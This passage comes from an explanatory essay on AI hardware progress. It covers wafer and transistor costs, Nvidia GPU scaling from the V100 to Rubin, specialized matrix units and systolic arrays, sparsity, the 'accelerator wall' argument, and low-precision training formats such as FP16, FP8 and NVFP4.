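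Press reports agree that a 2 nm wafer costs about $30,000 but disagree on the price of a 3 nm wafer. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, cites a report of a 66 percent increase, which implies about $18,000 for 3 nm. TrendForce cites one report of $20,000 and another of $25,000 to $27,000. A 2 nm wafer holds about 15 percent more transistors than a 3 nm wafer, so each transistor costs more if the wafer price rises by more than about 15 percent.

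| Price of a 3 nm wafer | Increase to $30,000 | Cost per transistor at 2 nm |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | 67% | 45% higher |
| $20,000 | 50% | 30% higher |
| $25,000 | 20% | 4% higher |
| $27,000 | 11% | 3% lower |

The cost per transistor has at best stayed about level, and the next process may raise it. TSMC is considering charging up to $45,000 a wafer for its A16 process, according to HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*, and SemiMedia expects A16 to be about 10 percent denser. At that price and density, each transistor would cost about a third more than at 2 nm.

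Sims also mentions an analysis that concludes the cost per transistor has not fallen for over a decade, which seems too strong. *Defying Moore* shows the cost falling by more than half between 16 nm and 5 nm, or about 15 percent a year. That is not far below the 17.5 percent a year that Mack's figures gave for the period before 2015. The evidence for a stall is much stronger from 3 nm onward.

Some of the rise in the price of a transistor is profit rather than higher production costs, however, judging by Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*. It reports that TSMC is charging more for 7 nm and every newer node, and that managers told staff TSMC wanted a share of the higher prices that memory makers were getting.

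The wafer accounts for little of an accelerator's price. A $16,000 wafer holds about 63 chips of the H100's size, which works out to about $250 a chip, or $500 if half are defective. The H100 sold for $34,000, so tripling the price of the wafer would have added at most 3 percent to its price. Memory, packaging, design and Nvidia's profit account for the rest of the $34,000, so a calculation that leaves out the seller's profit describes this market badly.

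### Sixteen times the transistors in one GPU

Nvidia's data-center GPUs can be used to check the estimates for each node. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) lists transistor counts and areas up to the Blackwell generation. Power figures for the first three chips come from *H100 white paper* (Zhang), and those for Blackwell come from Nvidia. The newest generation, Rubin, earned $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia says Rubin has 336 billion transistors, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) reports that they are on two dies (single pieces of silicon) of around 800 square millimeters each.

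| GPU | Node | Transistors (billions) | Dies | Total die area (mm²) | Millions of transistors per mm² | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 21 | 1 | 815 | 26 | 300 |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 54 | 1 | 826 | 66 | 400 |
| H100 (2022) | 5 nm class | 80 | 1 | 814 | 98 | 700 |
| Blackwell (2024) | 5 nm class | 208 | 2 | about 1,600 | 130 | 1,200 |
| Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | 336 | 2 | about 1,600 | 210 | 1,800 to 2,300 |

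The number of transistors in one GPU grew 16-fold in nine years, doubling every 2.3 years. Density increased eightfold, doubling about every three years, and adding a second die contributed the remaining factor of two. Since the H100, higher density has contributed a factor of 2.1 and extra silicon a factor of 2.0.

The density of these chips rose 2.5-fold from the V100 to the A100 and 1.6-fold from Blackwell to Rubin, which matches the estimates for the nodes. But Blackwell is about 30 percent denser than the H100, even though its process would not fit substantially more transistors into the same area, according to a magazine article on Readly (2024). Part of the apparent effect of smaller transistors must therefore come from how designers lay out a chip.

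These figures show no sign of Dennard scaling. If it had held from the V100 to the H100, the clock would have sped up from 1.53 to about 3 GHz, and power per square millimeter would have stayed the same. The H100 runs at 1.78 GHz and uses 2.3 times as much power per square millimeter as the V100, including the power for its memory. Rubin uses three to four times as much as the V100. According to unofficial information in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, Nvidia raised Rubin's power from the 1,800 watts it originally announced to 2,300 to stay clearly ahead of a competing AMD chip.

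### Getting round the reticle limit

Nvidia turned to two dies because it could not make one die much larger. A lithography machine prints a chip by shining light through a patterned plate called a reticle. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. The V100 was already close to this reticle limit in 2017.

Blackwell has two dies of nearly the maximum size, side by side in one package, which software treats as a single GPU. The link along their shared edge carries 10 terabytes a second, over five times as much as a Blackwell GPU's links to other GPUs. Tirumala and Wong explain that Nvidia still makes each die as large as possible because communication within a die is fastest and uses the least energy.

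TSMC measures the size of such packages in multiples of the reticle limit, counting the memory as well as the processors. It now produces 5.5-reticle packages and plans 14-reticle packages for 2028, which would have room for about ten large compute dies. It also plans a 40-reticle system for 2029 that would take up about half the area of a wafer.

Joining dies puts more transistors in a GPU but does not make each transistor cheaper. Two dies need twice the silicon and, at the same speed, about twice the power, and the packaging costs extra. Joining dies is also difficult. Heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) reported that Nvidia presented Rubin Ultra, a GPU with four dies of 800 square millimeters each, in March 2026. According to unofficial information in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has dropped that design for one with two dies because of manufacturing concerns. For 2028, Nvidia plans to stack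 GPU dies instead, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026).

### How much physical room is left

Node names make transistors sound smaller than they are. An SRAM cell of 0.021 square micrometers has the area of a square about 145 nanometers, or several hundred atoms, on each side. Some parts of a transistor are only a few nanometers thick, but whole circuits still have room to shrink. Imec, a Belgian research institute, has presented a memory design for a hypothetical node beyond 2 nm that is about twice as dense as TSMC's 3 nm memory.

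Energy is the more serious problem. At room temperature, lowering a conventional transistor's control voltage by 60 millivolts reduces its leakage current by at most a factor of ten. This limit comes from the thermal energy of electrons, so better manufacturing cannot change it. Reducing the current by a factor of 100,000 therefore takes at least 300 millivolts, and the transistor needs more than that to switch quickly.

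Designers can get closer to this minimum if they accept slower chips. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) describes an experimental 5 nm Nvidia accelerator that runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so each switch at the lowest voltage takes about a fifth of the energy it takes at the highest, (0.46 ÷ 1.05)² = 0.19. But the clock drops from 1,760 to 152 MHz, so doing the same work in the same time would take nearly twelve times as many chips. Saving energy this way would be much more attractive if transistors were still getting cheaper.

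Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that hardware efficiency is approaching physical limits, naming power density and the fundamental energy limits of computation. The energy limits are still far off. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At its most efficient, Dally's test chip used about 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each operation on 4-bit numbers, more than three million times as much. An operation erases many bits, so the real margin is smaller but still very large. Power density already limits designers, and stacking will make it worse, because two stacked dies give off twice the heat from the same area.

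### Whether Moore's law has ended

The best argument that Moore's law continues is that Moore's 1965 prediction was about the number of components in a circuit, not their size. If a package counts as the circuit, Nvidia has nearly kept to a doubling every two years. A package with ten compute dies in 2028 would have five times as many as Rubin, which is faster growth than Moore's rate even if transistors do not shrink. However, joining finished dies does not make each component cheaper, which was Moore's economic reason for the growth.

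*Defying Moore* argues the other side by estimating how much smaller transistors alone improve performance. Traditionally, moving three nodes, from 12 nm to 3 nm, should make a chip eight times as fast. In the article's model, 64 percent of a language model's running time depends on arithmetic, 26 percent depends on how fast data arrives from memory, and 10 percent is other delays. Smaller, faster transistors speed up the arithmetic 14.5-fold and shorten the delays, but memory speed stays the same. Running time therefore falls to about 34 percent of the original, a speedup of only 2.9-fold. Most of the shortfall comes from holding memory speed constant. Nvidia raised it from 0.9 to 22 terabytes a second between the V100 and Rubin, so new GPUs could improve by far more than 2.9-fold.

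How far the pessimists were right depends on what they meant by the end of Moore's law. The end of Dennard scaling was no reason to expect a new slowdown, because it came more than a decade before 2018, and the fast growth in training compute that OpenAI measured happened afterward.

Pessimism about transistor density was premature in 2018 but justified soon afterwards. Doubling every two years from 2020 would have increased density nearly sevenfold by the end of 2025, but it increased 1.8-fold. The pessimists were most accurate about the cost per transistor. Estimates of this cost at 2 nm range from 16 percent less to 39 percent more than at 5 nm, so an assumption in 2020 that transistors would stop getting cheaper was about right.

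Thompson and colleagues inferred the price of an operation from this, but that inference is much weaker. Over twelve years, the speed at which a single Nvidia chip can run trained models rose roughly 5,000-fold, and Dally attributes only a factor of 2.5 to 3 of that to better manufacturing processes.

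## Specialized chips: getting more operations from each transistor

Dally attributes most of that 5,000-fold gain to changes in chip design that let transistors do more arithmetic. Such changes could help a lot because ordinary processors spend very little of their energy on arithmetic.

### The cost of an instruction

Before a processor can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction from memory, decode it, and fetch the numbers it applies to. A general-purpose processor also predicts which instructions are coming and starts on them early, discarding the work if the prediction was wrong. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, puts the energy of one instruction on an ARM A-15 processor at 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Adding two 16-bit integers takes 0.032 picojoules, about 1/8,000 as much.

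Prediction is useful in ordinary programs, where the next step often depends on the last result. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications (a matrix is a table of numbers), which follow the same steps whatever the numbers are. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) lists branch prediction, speculative execution and deep hierarchies of cache memory among the features that are unnecessary for machine learning.

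GPUs don't use prediction, but most of their energy also used to go to overhead. Dally estimates that a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers it operates on, however much arithmetic the instruction calls for. All figures are converted to a 45 nm process.

| Instruction | Energy for arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Overhead as share of total |
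|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 2,000% | 95% |
| Four multiply-adds | 6 | 500% | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 110 | 27% | 21% |
| 8-bit integer matrix instruction | 160 | 19% | 16% |

The 22 and 16 percent that Dally's slides give for the matrix instructions are shares of the total energy, while the 2,000 and 500 percent are relative to the energy used by the arithmetic.

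Nvidia introduced the 16-bit matrix instruction with the V100 in 2017. It multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The circuit that executes it is called a matrix unit, or a tensor core in Nvidia's terms. Spreading 30 picojoules of overhead over 128 operations instead of two reduces the total energy per operation from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, with no improvement in the transistors.

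The V100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers was 125 trillion operations a second, up from 21 trillion for the previous year's P100, although the manufacturing process had hardly changed. Carey and later forecasters relied on price data for 32-bit operations, which could not show this jump.

But a designer can remove this overhead only once. In a lecture published as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally puts the remaining overhead at about 11 percent on current GPUs. Removing it would let a chip do at most about 12 percent more arithmetic with the same energy.

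### How a systolic array works

Reading memory is the other large use of energy, even when the memory is on the chip itself. According to Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits and 50 from a large memory elsewhere on the chip, compared with 1.1 picojoules for multiplying two 16-bit numbers. A chip therefore saves energy by using each number it reads many times. Matrix multiplication makes this possible, because multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications but only 2n² input numbers, so each input is used in n multiplications.

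Google's first TPU applied this idea on a much larger scale than the V100 later did. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) traces the chip to a 2013 projection that Google would need to double its data centers if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google designed and installed the chip in 15 months. Most of its arithmetic happens in a systolic array, a grid of 256 × 256 simple circuits that pass numbers to their neighbors in a fixed rhythm.

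Suppose a layer of a neural network turns N inputs into N outputs, each of which is a weighted sum of all the inputs. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) describes the steps:

1. The chip loads one weight into each circuit, where it stays.
2. In the first clock cycle, the top circuit of the first column multiplies the first input by its weight and passes the product down.
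3. In the next cycle, the circuit below multiplies the second input by its own weight, adds the product it has received, and passes the sum down.
4. After N cycles, the first output leaves the bottom of the column.
5. The second column receives the same inputs one cycle later and calculates the second output, and so on across the grid.

A new set of inputs can enter every cycle. On an N × N grid, a batch of B sets takes 2N + B cycles, so a batch of 200 on a 256 × 256 grid would take 712 cycles and leave the circuits idle most of the time. The TPU avoids this by sending in the next batch before the previous one has finished, so each batch effectively takes only B cycles.

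In each cycle, the full grid reads 256 inputs and does 65,536 multiply-adds without having to write the partial sums back to a large memory. At 700 million cycles a second, counting each multiply-add as two operations, that makes 92 trillion operations a second. The control circuits occupy 2 percent of the chip.

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six neural networks that represented 95 percent of Google's work with trained models. On average, weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as an Intel server processor and 15 times as fast as one die of an Nvidia K80 GPU. Whole TPU servers did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the Intel servers and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU servers. Smaller transistors cannot explain these gains, because Google and Nvidia both used a 28 nm process and Intel used a more advanced 22 nm one. The TPU was also at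 most half the size of the Intel chip.

The test favored the TPU in some ways. The TPU used 8-bit integers, for which the K80 had no fast mode, and strict limits on response time forced the other chips to work in small, inefficient batches. The TPU could not train networks, so Google kept buying GPUs for that. Even on suitable work, it averaged only 21 trillion operations a second, against a peak of 92 trillion, mainly because weights arrived too slowly from memory. On one of the six networks, it was no faster than the K80.

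A larger grid would not have helped. One network used a 600 × 600 matrix, which a 256 × 256 grid processes in nine steps, taking 18 microseconds. A 512 × 512 grid needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. The larger grid is slower here because much of it goes unused.

Nvidia has enlarged its matrix units more cautiously. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimate in the SemiAnalysis article *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that the units grew from 32 × 32 in the H100 to 64 × 64 in Blackwell. Larger units reuse data better, but they are harder to program, and a single defect disables more of the chip. Dally also warns against building a particular model's methods into hardware. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with a new form of attention (the step that relates each word to the others), a chip with the old form wired in would have been of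 little use. Matrix units are a fairly safe specialization because almost any neural network can use them.

### Where the 5,000-fold gain came from

Dally's chart starts with Nvidia's K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations a second, and ends with the Blackwell B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion. Speed grew about 5,000-fold, doubling every year. Doubling every two years would have given a 64-fold gain. Dally divides the 5,000-fold gain as follows.

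| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats (32 bits to 4) | 32 | 5.0 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing process (28 nm to 4 nm) | 3 | 1.6 |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 | 1.0 |
| Two dies instead of one | 2 | 1.0 |
| Product | 4,800 | 12.2 |

In 2023, before Blackwell, Dally broke down a 1,000-fold gain into factors of 16 from number formats, 12.5 from complex instructions, 2.5 from the process and 2 from sparsity. Blackwell then added factors of 2 from shorter numbers, 2 from the additional die and 1.2 from the process, but no further gain from complex instructions.

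These are a manufacturer's round numbers, and one can divide the gain differently. Dally credits the manufacturing process only with better performance per watt, not with the additional transistors it made room for. Between the V100 and the B200, speed on the chart rose 160-fold. The number of transistors rose tenfold, the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers made the chip four times as fast, and sparsity doubled its speed again, which leaves a factor of only 2 for all other design improvements. On this accounting, additional transistors contributed more than anything else after 2017.

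The accounts also differ on how much smaller number formats helped. Dally credits the move from 16 bits to 4 with a factor of 8, based largely on the energy multiplication takes. On Nvidia's recent chips, halving the number of bits generally only doubles the speed, so the same move gives a factor of 4.

The chips also use more electricity. Dally says efficiency rose 1,250-fold, so a 5,000-fold gain in speed implies about four times the power. In the 2026 lecture, which repeats the breakdown, he says the gain is "really 2,500" for a single die.

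Peak speed can also rise much faster than useful speed. When a language model writes an answer for one user, the chip has to read every weight from memory for each new word or part of a word, and it uses each weight in only one multiplication. Faster matrix units do little to speed up this work. Even when a task involves plenty of arithmetic, other circuits can limit the speed. According to Patel and colleagues, the exponential functions in the attention step take an H100 as many cycles as the 8-bit matrix multiplications do. Unless programmers overlap the two closely, the matrix units sit idle for up to half the time. Nvidia made the circuit for exponentials 2.5 times as fast in a later version of Blackwell.

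### Sparsity in advertisements and in use

Many of the weights in a trained network are close to zero, and developers can often set them to zero with little loss of accuracy. A chip that skipped the multiplications by zero would do the same job with less work. But the zeros fall in irregular places, and matrix units need numbers to arrive in a regular pattern. Dally spent four or five years trying to solve this problem and describes several of the resulting designs as bad ideas.

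In 2020, with the A100, Nvidia adopted a method that forces the zeros into a pattern. In every group of four weights, the developer sets at least two to zero, usually the smallest, and retrains the network to make up for the loss. The chip stores only the remaining two and their positions, which it uses to pick out the matching inputs. It then does an ordinary matrix multiplication of half the size. Engineers call this 2:4 sparsity, and Nvidia counts it as doubling the chip's speed.

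The actual gain is usually smaller. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) found that sparsity made the matrix multiplications in a language model 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast with 8-bit numbers and 1.4 times as fast with Nvidia's 4-bit format. Those gains apply only where arithmetic is the bottleneck. *SpenseGPT* (2026) found that on a B200, the sparse version was up to twice as fast as the ordinary one for large batches but sometimes slower for small ones.

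Training is harder still, because the weights keep changing. The system has to impose the pattern again at every iteration, as *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) points out. *ELAS* (2026) reports that early attempts often failed to train reliably with modern optimizers, the procedures that adjust the weights. Researchers have since found smoother ways of choosing which weights to drop, and some apply the pattern to the network's intermediate results instead. Patel and colleagues exaggerate when they write that "no one uses" 2:4 sparsity, but anyone estimating the cost of a large training run should probably leave it out.

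Nvidia is still pursuing sparsity. Rubin has what Nvidia calls adaptive sparsity, which ServeTheHome reports is for training as well as inference (running trained models). But Nvidia advertises 50 petaflops "with sparsity" for inference and only 35 for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) gives 10 petaflops for Rubin's predecessor, Blackwell, in the same 4-bit format, which is half of Dally's figure and evidently excludes sparsity. Huang's claim that Rubin offers five times the computing of Blackwell with 1.6 times the transistors therefore matches the inference figure. For training, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast, or about 2.2 times as fast per transistor.

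Dally's total shrinks in the same way. Without sparsity, and with 8-bit numbers instead of 4-bit ones, a B200 does about 5,000 trillion operations a second, 1,270 times as many as the K20X. With 16-bit numbers the gain is about 630-fold, which is still a doubling every 1.3 years for twelve years and far more than the threefold gain Dally attributes to the manufacturing process. These gains are per GPU, though, and the price of a GPU also rose.

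### The accelerator wall

In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), the Princeton engineers Fuchs and Wentzlaff made the most detailed case against relying on specialized chips. They argued that these chips had improved mainly because they contained more and better transistors, and would therefore stop improving soon after transistors did.

To separate the two effects, they defined a chip's specialization return:

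chip specialization return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the physical chip alone

Suppose a new chip has twice as many transistors as an old one and each switches 1.5 times as fast. It should be three times as fast even if its designers had no new ideas. If it is six times as fast, the specialization return is 2.

To calculate the expected gain, Fuchs and Wentzlaff modeled what a chip of a given size, process node, clock speed and power can do, using the datasheets of 2,613 processors (1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs). They estimated how many transistors fit on a chip, then how many of those the chip can run at once without exceeding its power limit. In their model, an 800-square-millimeter chip at 5 nm loses about 70 percent of its potential speed if it is limited to 800 watts.

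They then applied the model to chips for four tasks. Chips designed only for mining Bitcoin had become 510 times as fast for their area, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a specialization return of 1.7. GPU frame rates in video game tests had risen four- to sixfold in six years, with a return between 0.95 and 1.44. The return on Nvidia's 16 nm Pascal GPUs was about the same as on its 65 nm chips several generations earlier. For the fastest video decoders, the return was below 1, meaning the designs had improved less than the transistors had.

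Neural networks were the exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied them on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture, and found returns of up to 6. But returns had stopped rising among the fastest designs, and the two researchers expected the whole field to level off as it matured.

They attributed this to the limited number of ways to arrange a given computation on a given number of transistors. Moving to a new kind of chip can bring an enormous gain, as when Bitcoin miners went from CPUs to dedicated chips, but only once. The tasks that suit specialized hardware best are stable, repetitive and well understood, and for the same reasons designers soon run out of improvements. In a summary for Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the gains from optimization "non-recurring".

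To estimate the remaining gains, they fitted curves relating performance to physical capability for the best chips at each task. They extended the curves to the largest chip they thought possible at 5 nm, which the industry's 2017 roadmap treated as the final node. The low estimates assume that performance rises with the logarithm of physical capability, and the high estimates assume that it rises linearly.

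| Task and type of chip | Gain in speed so far | Further gain in speed | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks on FPGAs | 22.5× | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |
| Graphics on GPUs | 16× | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Video decoding on dedicated chips | 64× | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| Bitcoin mining on dedicated chips | 600× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |

They made no projection for GPUs running neural networks, the chips AI developers went on to buy. They also cautioned that their neural network data covered only four years and that mature tasks are easier to predict.

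### Later chips and the wall

Several of the physical assumptions failed. The industry moved past 5 nm to 3 nm and 2 nm. The projection for GPUs allowed 345 watts, but the H100 uses 700 and Rubin at least 1,800. The model was accurate for a single die. It predicted about 100 billion transistors for a large chip at 5 nm, close to the number on each Blackwell die. But joining two dies gave designers more transistors without a new node. Fuchs and Wentzlaff had suggested integration within the package as a way around the wall.

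The assumption about the last node mattered less than one might expect. Blackwell is still a 5 nm class chip, but without sparsity it does about ten times as many 4-bit operations a second as the H100 does 16-bit ones. It has 2.6 times as many transistors, and the rest of the gain comes from using shorter numbers.

Whether specialization kept getting more operations from each transistor depends on whether one counts operations on those shorter numbers. Dividing the peak speeds that Dally, Patel and colleagues, SiliconANGLE and Tom's Hardware give by each GPU's transistor count gives a rough measure of the specialization return. The figures below are in trillions of operations a second per billion transistors, without sparsity. The 16-bit figure for Blackwell assumes half the 8-bit speed, as on the H100.

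| GPU | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 6 | | |
| H100 (2022) | 12 | 25 | |
| Blackwell (2024) | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Rubin (2026) | 12 | 52 | 104 |

Fuchs and Wentzlaff's pattern fits well when all the chips are compared on 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 is 7.9 times as fast as the V100, with 3.8 times the transistors and a 16 percent faster clock. Dividing the speedup by those two increases leaves a return of about 1.8. The return then stops growing, since Rubin is four times as fast as the H100 but has 4.2 times the transistors.

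Measured in each chip's fastest number format, speed without sparsity rose 280-fold from the V100 to Rubin while the number of transistors rose 16-fold, so each transistor does more than 17 times as many operations per second. That is much more than a reader of the 2019 projections would have expected, although a 4-bit operation is less useful than a 16-bit one. Fuchs and Wentzlaff recognized simpler arithmetic as a form of specialization and gave the TPU's 8-bit integers as an example. But they extended a curve from four years of FPGA designs, which could not show how much further developers could shorten the numbers.

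Nvidia achieved some of these gains by giving up other abilities. A later version of Blackwell, the B300, is about 50 percent faster with 4-bit numbers because Nvidia removed many of the 64-bit circuits that scientists use for simulations. Rubin does only 250 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, about an eighth as many as the H100. Dally's chart is labeled in 8-bit integer operations, and on that measure alone performance has fallen. Thompson and colleagues had expected diminishing returns for this reason. They were right that specialization gives up generality, but chips still had a lot of generality to give up.

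The argument that such gains do not recur still holds. Designers have already removed nearly all the instruction overhead, and GPUs have fewer circuits left over from other uses to replace. Dally accepted part of this argument in 2026, saying that some of the easy gains were gone and that going beyond 4-bit numbers would be harder than going from 32 bits to 16. But he still sees room for several more doublings, some of them from formats with fewer than four bits.

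Carey's most optimistic case in 2018 allowed for a 1,000-fold gain from specialized hardware on top of ordinary progress. Dally's factors for number formats, instructions and sparsity multiply to 800, but they start in 2012 and include the matrix units of the V100, which was already on sale when Carey wrote. The 17-fold gain per transistor since then is a better comparison. Developers get most of that gain only if they can train their models with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.

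## Lower-precision arithmetic: doing the same training with fewer bits

Training adds up many tiny corrections, so it is not obvious that it could work with 8-bit numbers, let alone 4-bit numbers, which can take at most sixteen values. How few bits developers can use depends on how computers store numbers.

A floating-point number uses one bit for the sign, several bits for the exponent (a power of two), and the remaining bits, called the mantissa, for the digits. For example, 6.5 is 1.101 × 2² in binary. The mantissa holds only the digits after the point, because the first digit is nearly always 1. Extra exponent bits widen the range of sizes a format can represent, and extra mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighboring values.

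| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| FP8 (the E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

Apart from zero and the sign, FP4 has only the values 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

A multiplier circuit adds the two exponents and multiplies the two mantissas as in long multiplication, with one small product for each pair of digits. Counting the leading 1, FP32 needs 24 × 24 = 576 small products, FP16 needs 121, FP8 needs 16 and FP4 needs 4. The circuit's area and energy use shrink roughly in proportion to the number of small products, while memory traffic shrinks only in proportion to the total number of bits. Dally's factor of 32 for the move from 32 bits to 4 lies between the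 eightfold saving in traffic and the 144-fold saving in small products.

### Training with 16-bit numbers

Seven months before OpenAI published the compute trend, Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, showed how to train with FP16 without losing accuracy. Their method keeps FP32 for the few places that need it. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The system keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and makes a rounded FP16 copy.
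2. It runs the examples through the network with the FP16 copy. The matrix units multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in FP32.
3. It calculates the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and multiplies it by a constant.
4. It works backward through the network in FP16 to find the gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Because of the constant, every gradient comes out too large by the same factor.
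5. It divides the gradients by the constant and uses them to correct the FP32 master copy.

The master copy is necessary because corrections can be too small to change a weight stored in FP16. Suppose a weight is 1 and each correction is 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024. The next FP16 value above 1 is about 1.001, so each sum rounds back to 1, and ten thousand corrections leave the weight unchanged. In FP32 they would raise it to 3.44. When Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech recognizer without the master copy, its accuracy was 80 percent worse in relative terms.

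Multiplying the loss by a constant keeps small gradients from becoming zero. FP16 turns anything smaller than 2⁻²⁴ into zero, which would have erased about 5 percent of the speech recognizer's weight gradients. One network for locating objects in photographs failed to train in FP16 until the researchers multiplied its loss by 8. It then scored 77.1 percent, compared with 76.9 percent in FP32. If the constant is too large, gradients overflow. Modern software therefore raises the constant as long as no gradients overflow and lowers it when they do, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains.

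The master copy takes extra memory, but intermediate results use most of the memory in training, so total use still falls by about half. BF16 simplifies the procedure because it has the same exponent range as FP32 and needs no loss scaling. But its precision is only about 0.8 percent, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends FP32 master weights for long runs.

### How a price comparison missed the gain

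Lohn and Musser found that the A100 of 2020 offered only 5 percent more operations per dollar than the V100 of 2017, based on each chip's 32-bit speed and hourly rent on Google Cloud. But developers were already training large models with 16-bit matrix units, and on those the A100 offered about twice as many operations per dollar.

| | V100 | A100 | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $2.48 | $2.939 | |
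| 32-bit speed (trillions of operations a second) | 14 to 16.4 | 19.5 | 0 to 18% |
| 16-bit matrix speed (trillions of operations a second) | 125 | 312 | 111% |

The 16-bit speeds come from Dally's chart. Its figure of 1,248 trillion for the A100 is for 8-bit integers with sparsity, so one has to halve it twice. Price-performance would double every 43 years if it gained 5 percent in three years, but with a gain of 111 percent it doubles every 2.8 years.

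Carey's 32-bit price data also left out the gains from lower precision. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found that chips got 36 percent faster a year at 16-bit arithmetic, with a similar trend at 32 bits. It also found that shorter number formats and matrix units brought further gains.

Lohn and Musser did consider lower precision. They noted that GPT-3 used 16-bit numbers and that Nvidia's newest chips could train two to three times as fast as those of 2017, which fits the ratio of 312 to 125. But they left this gain out of the price comparison and thought such techniques were "quickly reaching practical limitations."

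Their starting price was also sound. To estimate the supply of chips, they assumed 163 trillion operations a second, a speed researchers had measured on A100s and more than eight times the chip's 32-bit peak. At that speed and the rent above, one petaFLOPS-day costs about $430, close to the $450 in their forecast. The 32-bit comparison therefore distorted only their view of how fast the price was falling. It made constant prices look realistic, although the chips they compared fit another scenario they tried, in which computation per dollar doubled every two to four years.

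### Scale factors for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Formats with fewer than 16 bits have too little range for the values in a neural network, which can differ by factors of many thousands. Engineers therefore divide the numbers into blocks and store a scale factor for each block. For example, the largest value in the 4-bit format FP4 is 6, so if the largest magnitude in a block of four values is 0.24, the scale factor is 0.24 ÷ 6 = 0.04.

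| Step | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.012 | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Divided by 0.04 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −2.25 | 6 |
| Rounded to FP4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2 | 6 |
| Multiplied by 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.24 |

The result is rough but usable. If the last value were 2.4, the scale factor would be 0.4 and the other three values would round to zero. With smaller blocks, one such outlier affects fewer values.

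FP8 training normally used one scale factor for a whole matrix. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a finer scheme, with one factor for every 128 intermediate results and one for every 128 × 128 block of weights. DeepSeek's engineers also found that the matrix units on their Nvidia H800 chips kept only about 14 bits when adding up FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of nearly 2 percent. The engineers fixed this by moving the partial sums to ordinary FP32 circuits after every 128 products.

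Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 numbers. Each block has an 8-bit scale factor, and the whole matrix has another in FP32, so each number takes up about 4.5 bits. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors, so the largest scaled number in a block often falls well short of 6, the largest value the 4 bits can represent. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compared the two formats by training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Compared with BF16, the final loss was about 1.5 percent higher with NVFP4 and about 2.5 percent higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 percent more data to match NVFP4's loss.

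Scale factors alone are not enough at 4 bits, and Nvidia's recipe adds further safeguards:

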